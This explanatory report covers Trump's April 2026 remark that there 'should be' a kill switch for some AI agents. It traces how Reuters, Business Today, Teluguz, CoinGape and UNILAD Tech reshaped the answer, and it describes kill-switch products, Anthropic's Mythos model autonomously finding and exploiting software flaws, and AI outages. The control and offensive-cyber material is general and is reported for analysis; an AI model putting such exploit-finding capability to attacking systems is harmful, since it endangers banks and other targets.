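# Reaction to Trump's April 2026 backing of an AI kill switch

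## What Trump was asked and what he answered

In an interview broadcast on the Fox Business Network on 15 April 2026, host Maria Bartiromo asked President Donald Trump whether there should be a "kill switch" for some AI agents. Trump answered "There should be" and, in the same sentence, began talking about America's lead over China in AI. Bartiromo did not follow up and next asked about the midterm elections. News outlets in several countries reported the answer, and people arguing about AI regulation cited it for months.

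A kill switch is any means of stopping an AI system in an emergency, but how much it stops can vary widely. Some are built for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions by themselves, such as running code or moving money. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that the software firm MuleSoft has built a product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a much broader measure, in which AI chips would not run without valid authorisation. Whoever withheld that authorisation could cut off a system's computing power. No button would turn off all AI, since the strongest systems run across many computers at once. Saying yes to "a kill switch" therefore settles little without specifying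 which system it would stop and who would give the order.

### Why the interview turned to banks

Bartiromo's questions about AI were mostly about banks because of a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic had announced on 7 April, a week before the interview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described it as a general-purpose frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) that could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to that machine.

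*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mythos found these flaws by working as an agent. Anthropic's researchers placed a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and told the model, in essence, "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this until it either reported no flaw or produced a bug report with a demonstration attack. Anthropic engineers with no security training left it running overnight and found a complete, working attack in the morning. On one set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

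The only example involving a bank was a browser attack that the researchers built with Mythos in one test. It let a malicious website read data from another site, such as "the victim's bank." The researchers reported no findings about any bank's own systems. Outsiders could not check most of the claims at the time because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic was withholding the details.

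The AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates advanced models, published an outside test of Mythos in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, and no model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. A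 large bank's systems are presumably well defended.

Later evidence mostly supported the half of Anthropic's claim that concerned exploiting flaws. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, pooled about fifteen benchmarks in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though the range was wide, from three to thirteen months. Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos's lead at finding flaws, since earlier models were already good at it and Anthropic's partners had sharply increased their spending on looking for them.

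Anthropic limited access to Mythos to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than putting it on general sale. The programme was meant to let them repair their own software before other companies built equally capable models. The named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and one bank, JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software.

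On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gathered the heads of the largest American banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg first reported the meeting two days later. Its article *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) listed the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned; Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems. *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (Azhar, Méndez and Thomas, 2026) cites a source who gave the same purpose.

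It is harder to judge how alarmed the two officials were. The meeting came at short notice, but many of the bankers were already in Washington, as White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett stressed when he confirmed the meeting on Fox News. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) carried his remarks. Hassett also told Fox News that there was "definitely a sense of urgency", and that the government's precautions included "Anthropic agreeing to hold back the public release of the model" until officials had worked things out. Anthropic's own announcement mentioned talks with officials but presented the limited release as the company's decision. Treasury Secretary Bessent's account was milder. He told a CNBC event that month that some banks were better at cybersecurity than others, and that the government wanted to be able to bring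 them together to discuss best practice, as quoted in Binkley and O'Brien's *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

Regulators class all the banks at the meeting as systemically important, meaning that trouble at any of them could spread through the financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence was a sign that the concern was about systemic risk. That is where Bartiromo's word "systemic" comes from. The officials were worried about hackers using a model like Mythos to break into banks, whereas the phrase "kill switch" more readily brings to mind an agent slipping out of its owner's control.

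### The exchange

Fox Business taped the interview on Tuesday 14 April and showed it the next day on Bartiromo's programme, *Mornings with Maria*. Senate Democrats posted a transcript by the transcription service CQ Factbase, *President Trump Speaks with Maria Bartiromo on Her Fox Business Show* (2026). Most of the interview is about other subjects, mainly the war with Iran, but also taxes, NATO and the Federal Reserve. AI came up at three points.

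AI first came up when Bartiromo said China wanted to beat the United States in everything "from space to AI" and asked whether America would win. "Well, we're leading in AI because of me," Trump replied, saying he deserved credit for letting technology companies build their own power plants. The conversation then returned to the economy and Iran.

Bartiromo later returned to AI. She described reports of an "emergency meeting" between Bessent, Powell and the banks, and the worry that "bad actors" would use Anthropic's model to hack into banks faster than the banks could respond. She asked Trump whether he saw this as a systemic threat.

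"Not systemic, we'll work it out," Trump said. He said AI was bringing in billions and even trillions of dollars of investment and would lead to cures for diseases, but that it had "some bad aspects" and "we have to be careful with it". The question had also mentioned Powell, and Trump began to attack the Fed chair over the cost of renovating the central bank's headquarters. The conversation then stayed for a long time on the building, a criminal investigation of Powell and whether the Senate would confirm Kevin Warsh as the next chair. Bartiromo tried once to return to AI ("On the AI thing"), but Trump talked over her about a Republican senator.

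On her second attempt, she began "Just to close the loop on AI" and asked whether, in a worst-case scenario, this could be the kind of technology that "undermines confidence in the banking system". Trump answered "Yeah, probably", and immediately added that it could also be the kind that "allows greatness in the banking system" and makes it safer.

Trump's two answers, "Not systemic" and "Yeah, probably", do not quite contradict each other, because Bartiromo had changed the question. She first asked him to judge the threat as it stood, then asked what might happen in the worst case. Someone can think a danger is manageable and still accept that the worst case would be grave. But a loss of confidence in the banking system is close to a textbook systemic problem, so Trump did concede something in his second answer that he had dismissed in his first, though he gave no sign of noticing the difference.

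Bartiromo then began the exchange that made the news. She asked, "So, should government have some safeguards?" and, without waiting for a reply, "Should there be a kill switch for some of these AI agents?"

Trump's answer began, "There should be but let me say we're leading in AI." Only the first three words of the roughly seventy-word answer addressed safeguards or switches. He went on to say that America was leading China "by a lot actually" and that companies were building plants nobody had imagined before. He also said that AI would be bigger than the internet, that there were "always difficulties when you're at this stage of something", and that AI could make banking bigger, safer and more efficient.

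Trump had made the boast about China before, using nearly the same words twice in one week in January. PolitiFact's *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI* checked it against the views of industry leaders and experts, who put Chinese models only a few months behind, though America's lead in chips was commanding. Treasury Secretary Bessent gave a similar figure on the day Fox taped the interview, telling a *Wall Street Journal* event that American AI was three to six months ahead, the Miami Herald reported. Although he was the administration's chief voice on the danger Mythos posed to banks, he also said the model would help keep the US ahead.

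### What "There should be" can mean

Because Bartiromo asked two questions and Trump gave one answer, the three words can bear more than one sense.

- Trump may have been agreeing that government should have some safeguards, and letting the kill switch go by as a colourful example. The general caution earlier in the interview ("we have to be careful with it") fits this.
- Trump may have been answering only what came last, and agreeing to a kill switch for some AI agents. The grammar favours this: "There should be" mirrors "Should there be", whereas the natural reply to "should government have" is "it should" or plain "yes".
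- Trump may have meant both. Bartiromo ran the questions together, and a listener could easily take the switch as her illustration of a safeguard.

The most natural reading is probably that Trump agreed to both the safeguards and the kill switch, though the wording supports the switch more clearly. The transcript doesn't rule out the other two readings.

Which question Trump was answering matters most for who would control the switch. The word "government" occurs only in Bartiromo's first question. If Trump was answering only the second, he endorsed a kill switch without saying who should control it, and one that an AI company built and controlled itself would fit his answer. On that reading, a reader can conclude that he backed a *government* kill switch only by applying the word from the first question to the second. *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges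 risks*, the Reuters report of the interview (Chiacu and Heavey, 2026), did this in passing by treating the switch as the government safeguard in question.

Under any of these readings, the scope is narrow. Bartiromo asked about "some of these AI agents", not about shutting down data centres, the industry or a whole model such as Mythos, and Trump did not widen the question. He did not name a mechanism, an agency or law that would supply the authority, or a plan to bring a switch about. Bartiromo introduced the idea, and Trump never said "kill switch", "safeguards" or "agents" in the interview.

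It is also unclear how much such a switch would have helped with the danger she had described. Anthropic supplied Mythos to its partners as an online service, through its own systems and those of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, so it could in principle cut off a customer who used the model to attack a bank. It could not cut off a criminal running a comparable model on private machines, who would be unlikely to shut it down voluntarily. Neither Bartiromo nor Trump discussed this.

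### Why the answer was news

Trump had called for action on AI in an earlier interview with Bartiromo, in February 2024, when he was a candidate. He told her that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" and that "something has to be done about this", The Washington Times (2024) reported. He was complaining mainly about faked video, prompted by a clip in which he appeared to endorse a product, and did not mention a kill switch.

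In office, however, Trump had worked to limit AI regulation. In January 2025 he revoked President Joe Biden's AI order, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) described as "onerous and unnecessary government control". On 11 December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the commerce secretary to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept conflicting ones. The order also called for a national framework to replace them. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) records that the administration released one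 on 20 March 2026. That framework, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), urged Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", to bar states from regulating AI development at all, and to create no new federal body to regulate AI. It also asked that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand frontier models and make plans for the dangers they might pose. It proposed no government power to shut down an agent or a model, but less than four weeks later Trump told Bartiromo that there should be a switch.

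## How news outlets reported it, from Reuters to India and Nepal

Reuters published a short story on Trump's AI remarks on the day of the broadcast. News outlets pay agencies like Reuters for stories they can run unchanged or rewrite, so one reporter's choice of words can appear in many places. At least three other websites later wrote about the remarks. None quoted anything from Trump's AI answers that Reuters had not already quoted, which suggests that their writers worked from the Reuters story, or from each other's, rather than from the interview.

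### The Reuters story

Chiacu and Heavey covered the AI remarks in about 160 words. They led with banking, reporting that Trump acknowledged AI posed risks to the banking system, said there should be government safeguards, and believed the technology could also make banking better and safer. They mentioned the kill switch once, in the third paragraph.

Reuters correctly reported the question as whether AI could undermine confidence in the banking system, and quoted Trump's reply in full. But it left out Bartiromo's opening words, "in a worst-case scenario", so "Yeah, probably" reads more like a forecast than it did on air. It also left out "Not systemic, we'll work it out", Trump's answer when Bartiromo asked about the threat directly. As a result, Trump seems a little more worried about the banks in the Reuters story than in the interview.

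The kill-switch exchange lost more detail. Bartiromo asked whether government should have some safeguards, and then whether there should be "a kill switch for some of these AI agents". Chiacu and Heavey merged these into one question, whether government should have "some safeguards on AI technology - a 'kill switch'". Their version removes any doubt about which question Trump was answering and makes the switch a government safeguard.

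It also replaces "some of these AI agents" with "AI technology", a phrase that neither Bartiromo nor Trump used. The new wording sounds as though the switch might cover the whole field, whereas a switch for some agents could be ordinary company software, like the MuleSoft product that can stop a single agent.

Chiacu and Heavey also cut the rest of Trump's answer, which was about America's lead over China, and ended the quotation at "be" with a full stop. In the Reuters story, Trump therefore appears to answer a policy question directly, whereas in the transcript he agrees in passing and changes the subject.

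This cut is fairly easy to defend, because the three words are accurate and Trump's remarks about China had little to do with safeguards. Leaving out "for some of these AI agents" is harder to justify. Those six words set the scope of the question, and the story had room for them, since it included a sentence on which day Fox taped the interview.

The headline, "Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks", refers only to banking, but the story's third paragraph gives the impression that Trump wanted a kill switch for AI in general. Neither matches Bartiromo's kill-switch question, which was not limited to banks and covered only some agents.

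Chiacu and Heavey cited cybersecurity experts who had warned that week that Mythos could "supercharge complex cyberattacks". The experts thought banks would find such attacks especially hard to handle because they run on old technology. Anthropic declined to comment on the warnings. The story did not mention Bessent and Powell's meeting with bank chiefs, which Bartiromo had used to introduce the subject.

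The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, and 93.5 The Lloyd, an American radio station, both reprinted Chiacu and Heavey's story on their websites with identical wording. The reprints added no mistakes, but neither told readers that the story had merged Bartiromo's two questions into one.

### Business Today reverses a question

The most serious error in the April coverage concerned banks. The Indian business magazine Business Today published *AI makes banking “better, safer and more secure”* (2026) on its website on 16 April. Directly under the headline, the magazine reported that Trump had said "Yeah, probably" when asked "whether AI could be trusted for the banking system". It repeated this in the body, crediting the interview to "Fox Business Network (via Reuters)".

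Bartiromo had asked Trump whether AI could undermine confidence in the banking system. He answered "Yeah, probably," conceding that it could do harm. Business Today reported the question as almost the opposite, which turned his answer into an expression of trust in AI.

Reuters had reported this question correctly, so someone at Business Today probably introduced the mistake when rewording the agency's story. The writer was most likely paraphrasing "undermine confidence in", changed "confidence" to "trusted", and accidentally left out "undermine".

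Two oddities in the article fit this explanation. Business Today introduced Trump's next remark, that AI could bring "greatness" to banking, with the words "But he also added". The "but" makes sense after an admission that AI could damage confidence in banks, not after a statement that AI can be trusted. Further on, the magazine wrote that "concerns also persist" about AI "undermining the very systems it is meant to secure". This may well be Bartiromo's question, reported without mentioning that she had put it to Trump and that he had answered yes.

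Business Today's headline leaned the same way. It reported Trump as saying that AI makes banking better, but he said only that AI "could also be" the kind of technology that does.

Business Today wrote that Trump thought governments needed some means to "control or shut down AI" when it became dangerous or people misused it, and never used the term "kill switch". Bartiromo had spoken of "government", presumably the American one, which Business Today changed to "governments". Her "some of these AI agents" had become "AI technology" at Reuters, and Business Today shortened that to "AI". It also added the power to "control" AI, whereas a kill switch only stops a system. Someone who had seen only the Reuters story could have made each change in good faith, but together they turned Trump's three-word answer about some agents into an endorsement of a general state power over AI.

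Business Today reported in its first sentence that Trump had talked about the risk AI posed to banks and had accepted the need for safeguards. An attentive reader might have wondered why he went on to say that AI could probably be trusted.

The article also had news that the Reuters story lacked. It reported that OpenAI had launched GPT 5.4 Cyber, a version of GPT 5.4 for security professionals, a week after Mythos appeared. It said that Anthropic was in talks with the Trump administration about Mythos, and that a company co-founder thought the government needed to understand such models. It called Mythos a "cybersecurity model", although Anthropic had announced it as a general-purpose model.

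### The error spreads

Teluguz's *Donald Trump Flags AI Risks in Banking, Backs Safeguards*, an undated article in English, contains a worse version of the same mistake. Business Today gave a question and an answer, so a suspicious reader could have looked up the question. Teluguz left out the question and reported that Trump "said AI could likely be trusted in banking".

Teluguz named neither Reuters nor Business Today, but it almost certainly relied on the Business Today article, or on something copied from it. It shares the error and covers nearly the same points in the same order, from banks and government control to Mythos, Anthropic's talks with the government and OpenAI's rival model. Teluguz also wrote that AI could make banking "more efficient", which Trump said at the end of his kill-switch answer and neither Reuters nor Business Today reported. This is a small sign that its writer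 heard the interview. But "efficient" is a common word in articles about technology, and a writer who had listened to the interview would probably have noticed that the question about trust was wrong.

Teluguz exaggerated the remark about control further, reporting that Trump "emphasized" the need for governments to "retain the ability" to control AI systems, and even shut them down, if the systems posed a threat or people misused them. Trump had moved on to America's lead in AI within the same sentence, without emphasising the point. "Retain" also implies that governments already had this ability, whereas Bartiromo had asked whether a switch should exist. Teluguz concluded that the comments showed a "balanced stance" and underlined the importance of regulation, though Trump had not used that word about AI in the interview.

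Searches of the Tamil and Nepali press turned up no report of the remark from April.

### CoinGape puts the switch in its headline

Reuters had mentioned the kill switch only in passing, but CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site, put it in the headline: "Trump Backs AI 'Kill Switch' as Crypto Firms Seek Access To AI Model". In the text, Adeyemi (*Anthropic Mythos*) wrote more cautiously that Trump agreed the government should have some safeguards, "possibly in the form of a kill switch".

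The headline is closer to the transcript than the text is. Adeyemi was sure about the government safeguards and doubtful about the switch, but Trump's answer fits the question about the switch better.

The doubt was still reasonable for someone relying on Reuters. Adeyemi credited Fox Business but wrote of safeguards "on AI technology", which was Reuters' phrase. Reuters put "a 'kill switch'" between dashes, and it is hard to tell whether Trump was agreeing to it or the reporters were giving an example. Bartiromo's second question would have made this much clearer.

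Adeyemi correctly reported that Trump thought AI could probably undermine confidence in the banking system. Another writer gave the opposite account of Trump's answer, though both seem to have worked from the Reuters story.

Half of Adeyemi's story covered the interview, and the other half covered the demand for Mythos among financial companies. The technology news site The Information had reported that the cryptocurrency exchanges Coinbase and Binance wanted access to the model. Coinbase's chief security officer, Philip Martin, had confirmed that the company was in close contact with Anthropic, and expected the model to speed up both attacks and defence. Adeyemi also cited a Bloomberg report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley now had access to Mythos and were testing it internally. Bartiromo feared that hackers would use such a model to attack banks,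 but neither she nor Trump mentioned that some of those banks were already using it.

The table compares the four accounts. Bartiromo asked whether AI could, in a worst-case scenario, undermine confidence in the banking system, whether government should have some safeguards, and whether there should be a kill switch for some AI agents.

| Outlet | Date | Headline | Questions as reported | What was left out |
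|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters (Chiacu and Heavey), reprinted by The Star and 93.5 The Lloyd | 15 April | "Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks" | Could AI undermine confidence in the banking system? Should government have safeguards on AI technology, a "kill switch"? | "Worst-case scenario"; "Not systemic"; "some of these AI agents"; the turn to China |
| Business Today | 16 April | "AI makes banking 'better, safer and more secure': US President Donald Trump" | Could AI be trusted for the banking system? | All of the above; the real banking question; the safeguards question; the term "kill switch" |
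| Teluguz | None given | "Donald Trump Flags AI Risks in Banking, Backs Safeguards" | None | All of the above; every direct quotation from Trump |
| CoinGape (Adeyemi) | None given | "Trump Backs AI 'Kill Switch' as Crypto Firms Seek Access To AI Model" | Could AI undermine confidence in the banking system? Should government have safeguards on AI technology, possibly a kill switch? | "Worst-case scenario"; "Not systemic"; "some of these AI agents"; the turn to China |

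### Iran and Powell got more attention

Many outlets that covered the interview led with something other than the AI kill switch. This pattern began before the broadcast with Fox Business' preview article, *Trump says Iran war is 'very close to being over'* (2026). It covered the ceasefire, the American naval blockade and the peace talks in Pakistan, but did not mention AI. It invited readers to watch the full interview at 6 am on Wednesday.

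The Iran remark had therefore been reported as far away as Malaysia before anyone outside Fox could hear the AI exchange. The Malaysian news agency Bernama published *Trump Says Iran War Is ‘Close To Over’* (2026), taken from Turkey's Anadolu, at 10:21 on Wednesday morning local time, when it was still Tuesday evening in Washington. Anadolu could quote Trump because a video excerpt was already on X. Fortune (2026) and ABC News' *Trump says in interview he views war with Iran as 'very close'* (2026) led on the same remark, as did NDTV's *US Iran War* in India. Their choice is understandable, since the war had by Fox Business's account killed thirteen American service members and thousands of people across the Middle East.

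After the full interview aired, the other big story was Trump's threat to fire Powell. Reuters' *Trump threatens to fire Powell if he doesn’t quit Fed board* (2026) was about four times as long as the agency's AI story. Chiacu and Heavey also worked on the Powell story, with their colleague Paul Simao, and it does not mention AI. Neither does AFP's *Trump says will fire Fed chair if he stays beyond mandate* (2026), which the Pakistani newspaper The News printed the next day. The Washington Times (2026), whose staff used AI to help produce its article on Powell, also left out the AI remarks.

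Reporters had much more to report about Powell than about the kill switch, which had no bill, agency or deadline attached. Powell's term as Fed chair was due to end on 15 May, and the Senate Banking Committee was to hold a hearing on his proposed successor, Kevin Warsh, on 21 April. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, was blocking Warsh's nomination while prosecutors were investigating Powell. Goldman, Mena and Leason added in CNN's *Trump says he’ll fire Powell next month if he stays* that the law lets a president remove Fed officials only "for cause".

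Some of the Powell coverage came from Trump's answer to a question about whether Mythos was a systemic threat. He turned from AI to the Fed chair, saying, "When you tell me about Jerome 'Too Late' Powell, he's a disaster."

Central Banking's *Trump to Powell* quoted that line near the top, but its opening did not mention that Trump was answering a question about the threat of AI to the financial system. The publication's readers work in or around central banks and had good reason to care about such a threat. Goldman and colleagues also left out the question, and quoted the same attack as part of Trump's long-running complaints about Powell and interest rates.

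### How the mistakes got in

Other stories from the interview contain similar slips, so the AI exchange was not unusual. According to the transcript, Trump viewed the war as "very close to over". Fox Business's preview had "very close to being over", as did Fortune, while Bernama and ABC News matched the transcript. The difference is trivial, but it shows how one outlet's error can reappear in another's article.

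Another AFP slip did affect the tone. When Bartiromo asked whether Trump would drop the investigation of Powell, he began "I'm not planning" and broke off, according to the transcript. AFP quoted him as saying "I'm not playing", which sounds like a threat. The error could be in the transcript instead, but "planning" is the more natural reply to her question.

The Reuters story on Powell has much the same problem as its AI story. Reuters quoted Bartiromo asking "You want Jay Powell out of the way?" and gave Trump's "If he's not leaving on time" remark as his response. In the transcript, two other exchanges come between them, and Trump's remark follows Bartiromo saying "And he said he's not leaving if, you know." The change did little harm, since Powell's departure was the subject throughout. But Reuters twice reported Trump's words accurately and Bartiromo's inaccurately on the same day, in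 stories by some of the same reporters.

Her unfinished sentence also left it unclear which job Trump was threatening. Powell was chair of the Fed and held a separate seat on its board that ran until 2028. Reuters reported that Trump would fire him from the board seat, while Bloomberg's *Trump Threatens to Fire Powell If He Doesn’t Exit Fed* (2026) reported that Trump would fire him as chair. Trump had given a brief answer to a vague question, as he had with "There should be", and reporters had to decide what the question meant.

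Journalists are expected to reproduce an interviewee's words exactly, but they routinely paraphrase the interviewer's questions. This usually does no harm, because most answers make sense by themselves. But "There should be" and "Yeah, probably" get almost all of their meaning from the question. An editor at Business Today who checked whether Trump had really said "Yeah, probably" would have found that he had, and might not have checked what he was asked.

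One of the two main errors was easier to catch than the other. Anyone at Business Today who reread the Reuters story could have seen that the question about trust was wrong. But the Reuters story didn't mention that Bartiromo had asked about only some AI agents, so a writer had to watch the interview or read a transcript to find that out.

Haste explains these errors better than bias does. In a single article, Business Today reported that Trump trusted AI with the banks and added a power to shut AI down. The first claim would undercut an attempt to make him look tough on AI, and the second would undercut an attempt to make him look relaxed about it.

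Fox's presentation of the interview also drew criticism, though over Iran and China. AlterNet's *Fact-checkers catch Fox host exaggerating Trump's claims about the war being over* (2026) quoted a critic, Blake, about a letter from Chinese leader Xi Jinping to Trump. Trump told Bartiromo that Xi had written "essentially" that China was not arming Iran, and Blake complained that she then described this as a denial "with no qualifiers". The transcript supports Blake's account of what Trump said. Fox Business' *Trump threatens to fire Powell, blasts Fed leadership as ‘incompetent’* also listed a clip whose title stated without qualification that Xi "denied arming Iran". Reuters had similarly shortened the kill-switch question by dropping the words that limited it.

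News coverage was still changing the remark a month later. On 22 May WLRN (2026), a public radio station in Miami, carried a discussion from the national network NPR about the administration's new interest in AI safety. An NPR reporter recalled Trump saying in a Fox News interview that "there should be regulations around AI". The reporter gave no date, but this was probably the Bartiromo interview, since the discussion placed it after the alarm over Mythos and the phrase "there should be" matches. A company can build safeguards into its own products, whereas regulations normally come from government. The discussion did not mention a kill switch. The reporter also described the administration's earlier view that any regulation would hold back innovation, so listeners could conclude that Trump had reversed that position on air.

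## UNILAD Tech's claim of immediate global damage

UNILAD Tech, the technology site of the British online publisher UNILAD, broadened Trump's answer all at once, while most outlets did so gradually. On 16 April, the day after the broadcast, it published *Trump backs 'kill switch' that would cause 'immediate' global damage and rid the world of AI*. Bartiromo had asked about "some of these AI agents", so the article warned of a switch that nobody in the interview had proposed.

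### From the headline to the evidence

According to the headline, Trump backed a kill switch, the switch would immediately cause damage around the world, and it would end AI. Only the first claim resembles anything in the interview. The words "that would" connect it to the other two and suggest that Trump endorsed a particular device with known effects, but he did not describe any device.

The article below the headline was about the USA rather than the world. An American order could not rid the world of AI, because Chinese companies run their own models on their own computers. Some developers also publish the files needed to run their models, known as open-weight models, and anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it.

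"Global damage" is easier to defend, since firms in many countries rent American models. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* surveyed financial firms, AI vendors and regulators across 151 jurisdictions. Of the financial firms, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. If America shut those companies down, their foreign customers would lose the service too.

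The headline put "immediate" in quotation marks, which normally means someone said it, but the word is not in the article's text. It also doesn't fit some of the harms UNILAD Tech listed, which would take weeks to appear.

UNILAD Tech took its predictions from an earlier UNILAD article and an answer by Google's chatbot Gemini, and it quoted no expert. The earlier article is not independent support because it came from the same publisher. Gemini's answer could be right, but a chatbot can list possible harms without giving readers a way to judge how likely or serious each one is. An answer about switching off AI across a country also does not show whether Trump had suggested doing so.

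UNILAD Tech's list included undetected fraud, flash crashes in financial markets, weakened cyber defences, and disruption to hospitals and traffic systems. None of these is absurd, but whether a given switch would cause any of them depends on which kind of AI does the work in these areas, and programs far older than AI agents do much of it.

### Fraud and flash crashes

Banks use AI to catch fraud. In the Cambridge survey, 57% of financial firms were at least piloting it for that purpose. The survey did not break fraud detection down by type of AI, but banks have scored card payments with statistical models since the 1990s. These models are a form of classical machine learning, in which a program learns from past cases to sort new ones. About 75% of the firms used classical machine learning and 52% used agents, though more than half of the firms using agents were still piloting them.

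A bank that lost its fraud model would have to fall back on fixed rules and manual checks, which would probably miss more fraud and delay more legitimate payments. So the prediction is reasonable for a switch that covered every kind of AI, but much weaker for one that covered only agents.

UNILAD Tech's prediction has some basis. If every trading program stopped at once, buyers and sellers would be harder to find and prices could swing sharply. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American markets plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. Automated trading programs were heavily involved, and prices fell further as some trading firms shut theirs down. This was more than a decade before companies began selling agents built on language models.

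But those programs mostly follow narrow instructions at great speed, and Bartiromo was not asking about them. Few firms let the newer agents trade on their own. On 26 October, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, published a survey of the industry. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that most firms used AI but that its use in autonomous trading remained limited.

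The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), relaying a *Financial Times* story, reported that about 80% of firms had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not allow AI to decide trades on its own. Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they were describing their own practices, so the percentages may not be exact.

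Financial officials have worried more about AI agents that keep running than about agents that stop. On the day UNILAD Tech's article appeared, British lawmakers published a letter from Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the bank was working with other countries to understand how agents might affect trading. One concern was herding, in which many agents buy or sell the same thing at once.

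In *Agents of change*, a June speech to a central bankers' forum, Breeden (2026) said that AI agents reacting in the same way could make volatile markets worse. She raised the possibility of "circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was still examining the danger in November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

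Breeden was therefore considering a kill switch to protect against the kind of event that UNILAD Tech expected one to cause. Both could be right, since stopping faulty programs can calm a market but suddenly removing all automated trading can unsettle it. The effect on prices also depends on whether trading pauses at the same time.

### Cyber defences, hospitals and traffic

Weakened cyber defence is probably the strongest item on the list. Withdrawing models such as Mythos would slow the repairs that Anthropic's partners were making with them. Breeden said AI was uncovering many flaws that banks and their suppliers needed to fix quickly, and that open-source models might be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. So a shutdown could hurt defenders more than criminals, who could keep using downloaded models.

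This harm would mostly build up over time. An undiscovered flaw would not become more dangerous on the day defenders lost their model, but it would if attackers found it first. Damage could come sooner at a bank that relies on machine learning to spot intruders, although that is again an older kind of AI than the agents in Bartiromo's question.

American hospitals also use a lot of AI, mostly the older, predictive kind. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records, up from 66% a year earlier, according to the US health department's technology office (ASTP, 2025). Health care has used predictive AI for decades. It can estimate how likely a patient is to return to hospital, and hospitals also use it for billing and scheduling.

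Generative AI, which produces text and other material, was less common. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* that 31.5% of hospitals used it in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year. The share is probably much higher now.

These figures measure how many hospitals have AI, not how well they would cope without it. If a hospital lost its risk scores, doctors could still examine patients and read their records, but they might notice a deteriorating patient later. Scheduling and billing could fall behind. The harm would be real, and in a few cases it could be grave, but it would be much less severe than hospitals ceasing to function.

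Traffic is the weakest item on UNILAD Tech's list. Cutting off a language model would not affect most traffic lights. Many run on timers or respond to sensors in the road, and cities used computers to adjust signals to traffic decades before generative AI. Lights that lose contact with a central computer can usually continue on a local timing plan. Driverless taxis are a better example of transport that depends on modern AI, and a sudden order to stop them could block streets.

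### What happens when AI services fail

AI services already fail often, and these outages give some evidence of what a sudden shutdown would do. On 23 November 2026, many of Anthropic's Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, began returning errors. The problems lasted 1 hour and 18 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). They affected Anthropic's chatbot, its coding and office agents, and the API that other companies use to access its models. Anthropic announced a fix 18 minutes after its first notice, and IsAIDownNow judged the service normal an hour later.

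A longer outage lasted from 05:07 to 08:31 UTC on 24 August, according to NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on August 24, 2026* (2026). NoCrash, which alerts companies to such failures, said an automated process that depends on Claude can run on schedule, get nothing back and fail without anyone noticing. That is a nuisance for most businesses, but it could be dangerous if the process were checking payments or patients. There were no reports of flash crashes or paralysed hospitals during either outage, though the errors may not have blocked every request.

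Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of AI service failures from January 2025 to October 2026 and measured their effects. He counted 709 disruptions that lasted between one and 24 hours and affected software developers using 17 companies' models. During about one hour in seven, at least one of those companies was having such a disruption.

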